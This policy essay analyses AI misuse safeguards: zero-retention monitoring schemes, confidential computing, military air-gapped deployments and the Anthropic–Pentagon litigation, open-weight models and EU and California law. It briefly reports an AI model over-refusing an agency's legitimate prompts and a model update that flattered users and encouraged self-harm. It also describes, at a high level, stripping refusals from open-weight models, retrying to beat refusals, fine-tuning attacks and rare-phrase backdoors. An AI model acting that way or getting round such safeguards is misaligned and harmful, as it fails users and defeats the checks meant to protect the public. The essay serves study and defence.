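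The privacy case has limits. Customers largely have to take zero data retention (ZDR) on trust, because they can't watch the provider's server delete their prompts. The people a hidden campaign would harm also have interests, though they have no contract with anyone involved. Still, the privacy case does establish that a provider should have to show why it needs to hold and read the text, when it could perhaps find the same patterns without doing either.

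Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It also expected the policy to hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention.

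### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The text stays in storage that the customer rents from a cloud company, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of the text and flag signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Over 100 customers helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

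EFS separates the jobs of storing the text, searching it and reading what the search finds, which the 30-day rule had given to one company. Many of these customers already monitored their own employees and had staff with clearance to read sensitive files. They were willing to let software look for misuse as long as no outsider held or read the text.

The customer receives a flag as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The security team can therefore send it to the software that collects its other alerts without spreading confidential text, and can look up the original conversation in its own storage. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves its systems.

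EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. At that time, it was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft.

In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR for their own internal business. AWS says this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock, after which AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption from a customer who misuses it. But for several months, some of its largest customers have been using the models without the search across requests that Anthropic had described as necessary. In effect, Anthropic accepted careful customer selection as a compensating measure. This is reasonable for a customer that already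 monitors its own staff closely, but it offers less protection if someone steals the customer's credentials.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. It gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that some risks appear only when several interactions are viewed together. Under ZDR the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems search it there. A version was also being developed in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

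The main difference from EFS is who learns about a flag. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account, but its staff don't see the text even when making that decision. A customer who disagrees can appeal and may choose to share the text as evidence.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He thinks both companies rely on signals derived from the text but disagree about who should keep the evidence. He adds that ZDR moves the work of investigating an incident to the customer.

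In August PSP was available only to early testers, and OpenAI planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper for September, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By November OpenAI had documented "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet some further technical requirements. The documentation gives no customer numbers, so it's hard to tell how widely customers have adopted it.

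OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after notifying it in writing. It has two ways of doing this:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs, and no human reads it unless the law requires this.
- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

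This lets OpenAI look closely at a few customers' text and leave the rest alone. The drawback is that the notice, while fair to innocent customers, also alerts guilty ones to the investigation.

For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention. Nearly all innocent requests are therefore not kept. But if investigators later discover a new kind of attack, they can search only the requests that the classifier flagged at the time.

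### Who sees a flag and who must act

The table compares these arrangements. The EFS row assumes that the customer has turned on all the options, since each is voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can read flagged text | Who learns of a flag | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
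| 30-day retention on Bedrock since the change | AWS | AWS staff | AWS | AWS |
| Ordinary ZDR | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy | The provider, about single requests | The provider |
| EFS | The customer | The customer's staff | The customer | The customer |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity | The customer and OpenAI |

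EFS works best against stolen credentials. Requests made with a stolen access key look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security notes, so a classifier that checks single requests will probably miss them. A search across several weeks of requests might reveal that the key has begun to be used for unfamiliar work at unfamiliar hours. The flag then goes to the company that owns the key, which has every reason to cancel it and can do so immediately.

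EFS works less well if nobody reads the alerts. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could suspend an account even when the customer's security team was off duty. Under EFS, the customer has to review the alerts, and Anthropic's announcement includes no deadline for answering them, so EFS by itself doesn't ensure that anyone responds to the misuse it detects. A contract could require the customer to acknowledge a serious alert within, say, 24 hours and allow the provider to suspend the account if the customer doesn't. AWS can already suspend customers who ignore its questions about possible abuse.

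A dishonest employee is a slightly harder case, since the flag goes to the employee's own company. A bank's security department is independent of its traders and will probably investigate, but in a firm of six people, the employee who caused the flag may well be the person who receives it.

If the whole company is the wrongdoer, EFS sends the evidence to that company, which can ignore the flag and also learns which of its activities the software noticed. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether Anthropic learns of the flag too, or only the customer does. If only the customer does, Anthropic must rely on classifiers that check requests one at a time, and on having chosen its customers well. A regulator assessing what EFS guarantees should therefore ask how Anthropic decides who is eligible. The design is much safer when the customer is a large bank under constant supervision than when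 it is a company that registered last month.

PSP does better here because OpenAI receives a signal that the customer can't suppress, and can suspend the account without reading any of the customer's text. But this can also penalize innocent customers. Suppose the security company with 90 borderline requests loses its access. Its best evidence for getting access back is the prompts themselves, and it may need to show them to OpenAI. But they describe weaknesses in its clients' systems, and its contracts may forbid sharing them.

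Another weakness of customer-held storage is that the customer could switch it off. To guard against this, the provider can check that the monitoring system can read the storage before answering each request, and refuse the request if it can't. Software can apply this rule exactly, and Bedrock's retention modes show that such a check is practical. The check is only possible while the model runs on servers that the provider or a cloud company operates, so it won't work on networks that the developer cannot reach.

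All these systems have difficulty detecting a campaign that involves several customers. If a thief steals keys from five companies, each company sees a fifth of the activity. Anthropic says EFS can find patterns across accounts, but doesn't specify in its announcement whether this includes accounts of different companies. To connect the activity, someone would have to combine signals from five separate stores on up to three clouds.

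### Confidential computing

Both EFS and PSP have to decrypt the customer's text to search it. The customer holds the keys but must let the provider's software use them, and it relies on the provider to make sure no person looks at the text while the software is running. Confidential computing is a way to enforce this technically.

Encryption ordinarily protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. A processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the server can then, in principle, copy it from memory. A processor built for confidential computing sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it with keys that never leave the chip. The server's operator can start or stop a program there but can't read the data it is processing.

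The customer also needs to know which program is running, and can check this through attestation. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The customer's system compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and hands over the decryption key only if they match.

A provider could run most of its monitoring this way. In the example, the program would load 30 days of requests into protected memory, find the 90 borderline ones, and use a language model to read them together. It would then send out a category and a severity, such as "possible intrusion, high", and erase the rest. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, an alert has 64 possible values, so it can carry at most six bits of information (2⁶ = 64), about as much as a single typed character. The provider would learn that something was wrong without learning much about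 the customer's business.

The classifier, the storage and the search across requests can all work inside protected memory. A human reviewer has to see the text outside it, so human review would still depend on the customer's consent. An alert is enough to suspend an account, but deciding an appeal usually requires the text as well.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. Somebody has to read the code to confirm that it sends out nothing except the alert. If every customer can read it, a criminal could become a customer and learn what the monitoring looks for. An independent auditor could read it instead, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

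Updates make this harder because a provider may need to change its detection rules within hours of discovering a new attack, and any change to the program produces a new fingerprint. Customers' protection will lag behind the attackers if they insist on approving each version, but they will learn very little from attestation if they accept every version automatically. A possible compromise is to fix the part of the program that controls what leaves protected memory and let the provider change only the detection rules. Customers would then need to approve new versions of the fixed part only, provided that its design stops the rules from sending out anything it does not permit.

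In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such techniques can improve both safety and privacy and give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates, appeals, security incidents and whom to trust among the unsolved problems. OpenAI's August announcement describes encryption and automated checks but doesn't say that PSP runs on confidential hardware. The company that operates the servers also has physical possession of the chips, which matters because, as Ansari found, attestation strong enough to convince a suspicious government still needs research. A bank that mainly worries about curious employees at its provider could accept today's versions of these techniques much sooner than a government that suspects the provider itself.

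## Deployments the developer cannot reach

Armies and intelligence agencies often keep their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, where a provider can't carry out any of the monitoring described so far, with or without zero data retention. New software reaches these networks on a physical disk or through a tightly controlled gateway. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

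### What an air gap removes

In these deployments, the developer can't monitor prompts and outputs, send new filters to the machines, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. When Anthropic retrained its classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, it could protect every Fable 5 user by updating its own service. On an air-gapped network, somebody would have to carry in the same fix, and the customer would have to test it before using it. The customer could also decline it.

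Some safeguards still work without a connection, though most of them depend on the customer:

- **Trained refusals** are part of the weights, so they go wherever the model goes. They can block a request even if the customer would rather they didn't. But the developer can't repair them remotely, so a user who finds a wording that gets past them can keep using it. A customer with full control of the weights can also train the refusals away.
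- **Filters shipped with the model** are separate programs. The customer's administrators run them and can usually loosen them or switch them off.
- **Cleared staff on site** are the developer's own employees, whom the government has vetted to handle secrets. They can report problems and advise users, but they see only what the customer shows them.
- **Logs** may be very detailed, because armies have their own reasons to record what their staff do. The customer decides who reads them.
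- **Contract terms** still bind the customer, but only as a promise.

### What Anthropic could see and change

The best public account of such a deployment comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one label aside on 27 August 2026. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic could and couldn't do.

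The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk and records the scores. The monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and it can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

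Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Much of this evidence comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in playing down its control. But the Pentagon, which had access to the systems and wanted to show the opposite, offered nothing to rebut him. That makes his claim much more credible than an ordinary company statement.

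The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that they feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

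Testing reduces the risk of hidden misbehavior but can't rule it out. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and testers who never typed that phrase would miss the problem. However, Judge Lin pointed out that many other IT suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

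The appeals court in Washington upheld the second label in September, under a broader law, and gave the argument about updates more weight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

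The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic has no control over a version it has delivered but a lot over the next one. If it learned that the military had broken the usage policy, it could refuse to supply another version, though the military could keep using the old one as long as it remained useful.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. Google followed in late April. Both accepted the term Anthropic had refused, which lets the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Both say they oppose the two uses Anthropic had banned, but their contracts treat those uses quite differently.

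OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause, added on 2 March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The clause also covers personal data that the government buys. This matters because, as Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), legal experts say US agencies may lawfully buy such data from brokers and feed it to AI. Google's contract reportedly says only that its AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

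OpenAI's contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if it later relaxes them, but the wording on human control in the published excerpt has no date. The excerpt dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing. Google's contract reportedly says the system "should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

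OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the classifiers and other protections around the model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, warns that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that the rest may weaken OpenAI's assurances. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

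OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs and updates the classifiers and has cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the deal at Google had left staff wondering whether the military would use their systems in dangerous ways that they could neither see nor verify.

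OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Google "can't veto usage", according to Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who publicly criticised the deal.

A cloud deployment can still be cut off from the internet if the cloud is classified. OpenAI would learn what its classifiers detect there only if the results reach an employee. Its cleared staff could receive them, but the company hasn't explained how alerts would reach them or how updates would get in.

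The table shows what each claimed limit amounts to.

| Claimed limit | Level of guarantee | Evidence an outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: contract clauses on surveillance and weapons | Promise | Excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish |
| OpenAI: classifiers that it runs and updates | Detection of obvious misuse; prevention if they can also block | OpenAI's description |
| OpenAI: no models on edge devices | Prevention, if OpenAI never hands over the weights | OpenAI's description |
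| OpenAI: cleared staff in the loop | Detection, of what the Pentagon shows them | OpenAI's description |
| Google: "should not be used for" | At most a weak promise | Press reports of the wording |
| Google: safety filters | Prevention, until the government asks for a change | Press reports of the wording |
| Anthropic: two banned uses | Promise | A court's findings |
| Anthropic: risk scores in Claude Gov | Detection, by the customer only | A court's findings |

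### What a classifier can tell about purpose

OpenAI's claim to verify its red lines is the most ambitious of the three companies' claims. Suppose a program sends the model 40 aerial photographs and asks which vehicles look like rocket launchers. In one unit, an officer compares the answer with other intelligence and decides what to do. In another, a second program passes the coordinates straight to a missile. OpenAI's clause might forbid the second use, but a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer could not distinguish it from the first, because both texts are the same in each case.

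Surveillance gives a classifier more clues. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones visited a certain building more than three times. If the phones belong to foreign soldiers, the request is ordinary military intelligence. If they belong to Americans and the building is the office of a protest group, the contract probably forbids it. American phone numbers or street names would help a classifier tell the difference, but the analyst might have replaced them with codes, perhaps for ordinary security reasons. The contract also forbids only "intentional" surveillance, and a classifier can't infer intent from a table of locations.

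Misuse is also easier to detect at scale. A classifier might miss one request about one American, but 50,000 similar requests in a week would stand out if someone compared them.

OpenAI could do better by asking the Pentagon to register each program that uses the model, state its purpose, and let cleared staff see where the answers go. Staff would then compare what a program does with its stated purpose, which is much easier than guessing the purpose from a prompt. This would work only as long as the Pentagon cooperated, since the government grants clearances and decides who needs to know what. Much of what the staff learned would also be secret, so they couldn't share it with the public or most of their colleagues.

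The ban on edge devices, such as drones that run the model on board, is easier to enforce because OpenAI can decline to supply the weights for them. OpenAI argues that its agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need an on-board model. A weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link would need one, but a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. The ban probably restricts the military little at present, since the DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large models are too big and slow to embed in a drone.

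OpenAI can expect to catch some crude or large-scale breaches if its classifiers and staff work as it describes, which is more than Anthropic could do with Claude Gov. But when asked about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, OpenAI says it is "confident that this cannot happen". To justify that confidence, it would have to be able to prevent these uses, and for many of them it has only detection or a promise.

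### The case against a supplier's veto

The government argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to interrupt lawful operations at all. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote after an earlier ruling in the government's favour that control over military operations lies with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

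There are good reasons for this view. Voters, legislators and courts can hold a government to account for how it fights, but they cannot hold a company's executives to account in the same way. A supplier also knows little about the operation it might interrupt, and soldiers could die if their software stopped at the wrong moment.

This can happen without bad intent. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. An army in combat might not have time for a fix. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If that is accurate, the arrangement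 would be a poor one for both the safeguard and military operations.

A limit that a supplier announces before the sale is different from an interruption in the middle of a battle, because a customer who dislikes the limit can buy from someone else. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on how customers use its product. "Any lawful use" also offers limited protection where the law is out of date, as it may be for data that agencies buy from brokers.

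The Pentagon treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently because OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. The amount of technical control doesn't explain the difference. By its own account, OpenAI runs and updates live classifiers on a military system, so it has more ability to interfere than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The appeals court similarly found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

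The government's argument is strong against safeguards that block a request during an operation, but much weaker against safeguards that only keep a record. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts without being able to stop them. Congress could require the Pentagon to show those scores to someone with the right clearance outside the chain of command, such as the department's inspector general. That person could investigate suspicious patterns afterwards, without any company being able to halt an operation. Like OpenAI's classifiers, the scores would have trouble distinguishing a prompt's purpose, but an inspector general can also question the people who wrote the prompts.

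### Phones and private data centres

Civilian users can put a model out of the developer's reach too. A small model that runs on a phone or laptop can answer without sending anything to a server. This protects the user's privacy and lets the model work without a signal, but the developer can't see the prompts.

Safeguards are usually easier to enforce on phones than on a military network, because most phones go online every day. The company that makes the phone's operating system can then send a new filter or remove a faulty model. It can also design the phone to reject altered model files. Laptops offer less protection because their owners can usually install whatever they like. Anyone who stays offline keeps the old version. For now, the models that fit on a phone are much less capable than the best ones in data centres, so there is less harm to prevent.

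Private data centres can hold much larger models. A hospital might run a developer's model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. The developer could give the software a licence that expires every 90 days, which would restore a slow way to withdraw the model. But the hospital might object for the same reason as the army, because a model that stops during an emergency could harm patients. A skilled administrator might also bypass the licence check.

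What the hospital has, and a classified network lacks, is a regulator who can visit. Suppose a health regulator requires the hospital to do three things:

- keep logs for 90 days in a form that its own administrators can't alter;
- install new filters within 14 days of receiving them;
- name a person who must review every serious alert.

An inspector could check all three in a day or two, and the developer wouldn't need to see any patient records. If the regulator instead ordered the developer to monitor the model, the developer could comply only by persuading the hospital to give it access.

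## Open-weight models after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually does not know who has copies or where they are kept. By contrast, a hospital that runs a model on its own servers has a contract with the developer and an address that an inspector can visit.

### What happens to each safeguard

Account bans, rate limits and monitoring do not work on a downloaded model, because all three depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. Users can run the model without an account, and only the speed of their own hardware limits how many requests they can make in a given time.

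Losing the rate limit matters because users can often get past a refusal by repeating the request. The UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, some of which the model refused. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times. A hosted model's provider could notice an account that keeps repeating a refused request, but nobody monitors a private copy.

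A developer can publish an output filter along with the weights, and a school or a bank will probably want to use it. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can easily switch the filter off. The same is true of separate software that adds a watermark to AI-generated output, as some laws require.

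Patching or recalling an open-weight model works only slightly better. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues say people download that model over three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. OpenAI could publish a corrected version and stop offering the old one, but existing copies would keep working.

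A patch for an open-weight model takes effect only if users choose to install it. Patches can still correct accidental faults, because a company whose chatbot encourages self-harm will install the new version as soon as it can. But they do little against deliberate misuse, since someone who uses a gap in the safeguards to write malware will keep the old version.

Being impossible to recall is also one of the main attractions of open weights. Customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, whereas no government or company can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

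Licence terms still apply after someone downloads a model, but nothing technical enforces them. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, bans military use and requires users to delete the model if Meta ends the agreement over a breach. To enforce these terms, Meta has to discover the breach, identify the user and find a court that will act. Copyright also may not protect weights, in which case the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it. Licences therefore work best against large companies with legal departments. Some developers don't try to restrict use. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything.

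A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can restore several safeguards by banning accounts, filtering answers and keeping records. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most individuals own, so many people use them this way. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another host, or rent servers and install the model without filters.

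### How long trained refusals last

A copied model keeps its trained refusals, but the training mostly teaches the model to decline certain requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, seemed to resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it resists prompts.

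In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested whether safeguards could be removed from open-weight models. Using a free tool and no specialist hardware, the newspaper removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave advice on releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code to steal credit card details. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer model, within 90 minutes of its release. The Irish Times carried the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

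The creator also said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his tool and downloaded them 13 million times. These are his own figures, and one person may be responsible for many downloads. The published account shows that removing the safeguards takes minutes and that most people who want an altered model can download one, but it doesn't establish whether the models' answers were accurate enough to help anyone do harm. Google told the newspaper that the removal of safeguards was a known technical challenge for all open models.

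Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates attacks on the model and rewards it for continuing to refuse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

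Researchers scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing compliance. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is not very dangerous. Attacks that met this condition pushed all 21 models, including the five hardened ones, above 0.74.

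The 40 settings matter because a real attacker can also keep trying. Developers of a defence often test it against only a few attacks, which makes it look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of this research that counted how many fine-tuning steps, the small adjustments that make up retraining, each defence withstood. Papers that proposed a defence often reported thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood several hundred.

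The leading open-weight models are much larger than most of those in this study, so they cost more to retrain, but the cost is still low for a criminal group. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, at about $1,200. An attacker may not need to spend that much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's experience with other open-weight models.

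### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more durable approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

The researchers filtered the data in up to two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a list drawn from specialist papers. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further attention. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the other version, they used a small classifier on part of the data to separate dangerous flagged documents from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

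The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much retraining as models withstood when hardened after their main training with the best existing methods.

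This is the best published result for a safeguard in open weights, but it has several limits:

- The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons work, so the results indicate only indirectly how much a filtered model would help a real attacker.
- The models were small, and the researchers didn't try to make them competitive with commercial ones.
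- The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the researchers had trained each model. A well-funded attacker could go much further, though collecting so much specialist text would be difficult.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. None of the defences that the researchers tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with such information.

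Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field. It doesn't reliably prevent a general tendency, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking knowledge is particularly difficult to filter out because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Removing this knowledge would also make the model worse at protecting software, and perhaps at writing it.

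### What the EU AI Act asks of open-weight providers

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market is a provider. Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

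Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative if the weights are public and the licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model above the 10²⁵-operation threshold to have. Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk further duties, whether or not the weights are public. The table compares the duties that apply to an open-weight model with systemic risk with what its provider can do.

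| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information (Article 53) | Can meet in full | Can update for its own versions, not for other people's |
| Copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | Can meet in full | Little more to do |
| EU representative (Article 54) | Can appoint one | The representative can speak for the provider but has no control over copies |
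| Evaluation, including simulated attacks (Article 55) | Can meet, including with safeguards removed | Can test its own copy against new attacks |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Article 55) | Can filter data, delay release or keep the weights private | Can publish warnings and safer versions |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 55) | Can set up a way for people to report them | Can report only what it hears about |
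| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Can protect the weights from theft | The weights are already public |

Developers can therefore meet most of these duties for open-weight models if they do the work before release. Only two, reducing risk and reporting incidents, require continuing control of the model or at least continuing knowledge of it.

Under the Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers comply, gives them two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to file a first report after they learn that their model was involved. If criminals use an altered model on their own servers to shut down a water company, the only record of the model's part may be on those servers. The provider will probably never learn of it, and so will never have to report it. But if a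 hospital's assistant gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital has a strong reason to complain to the provider. Provider reports will therefore reveal more about accidents than about attacks.

A provider can narrow this gap by publishing a contact address, following security companies' reports and searching public websites for altered versions. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that providers of open-weight models struggle to monitor misuse, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

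People who remove a model's safeguards mostly escape a provider's duties to test the model, document it and report incidents. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, although the person who does it may be breaking other laws.

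Article 93 also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open-weight model can comply by taking down its own download page and asking other websites to do the same. This stops new downloads from those sites but doesn't recover copies already downloaded. The Act's definition of recall, written for AI systems rather than models, covers any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return or shutdown. If the Commission read Article 93 the same way, a provider could comply by making a genuine effort.

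*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives an example of how little banning an AI service restricts access to the underlying model. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but anyone could still download the weights from websites such as Hugging Face. CEPS would like the EU to place duties on these websites.

### California's limited shutdown duty

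California's legislature tried to solve the recall problem by limiting what developers would have to be able to shut down. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined as stopping the training and any original or modified models that the developer controlled.

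Earlier drafts had been less clear, and open-source developers had objected that they might be responsible for copies they couldn't reach. The words about control resolved this objection by limiting the duty to machines the developer could switch off, so any competent developer could comply.

On its own, a shutdown requirement that covers only the copies a developer controls gives developers an incentive to publish their weights. A company that keeps its model private must be able to shut down every copy, while one that publishes the weights must shut down only its own copies and can do nothing about the thousands of others. SB 1047 would have addressed this by separately requiring developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For an open-weight developer, that duty would have mattered most just before release,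 when it could still keep the weights private.

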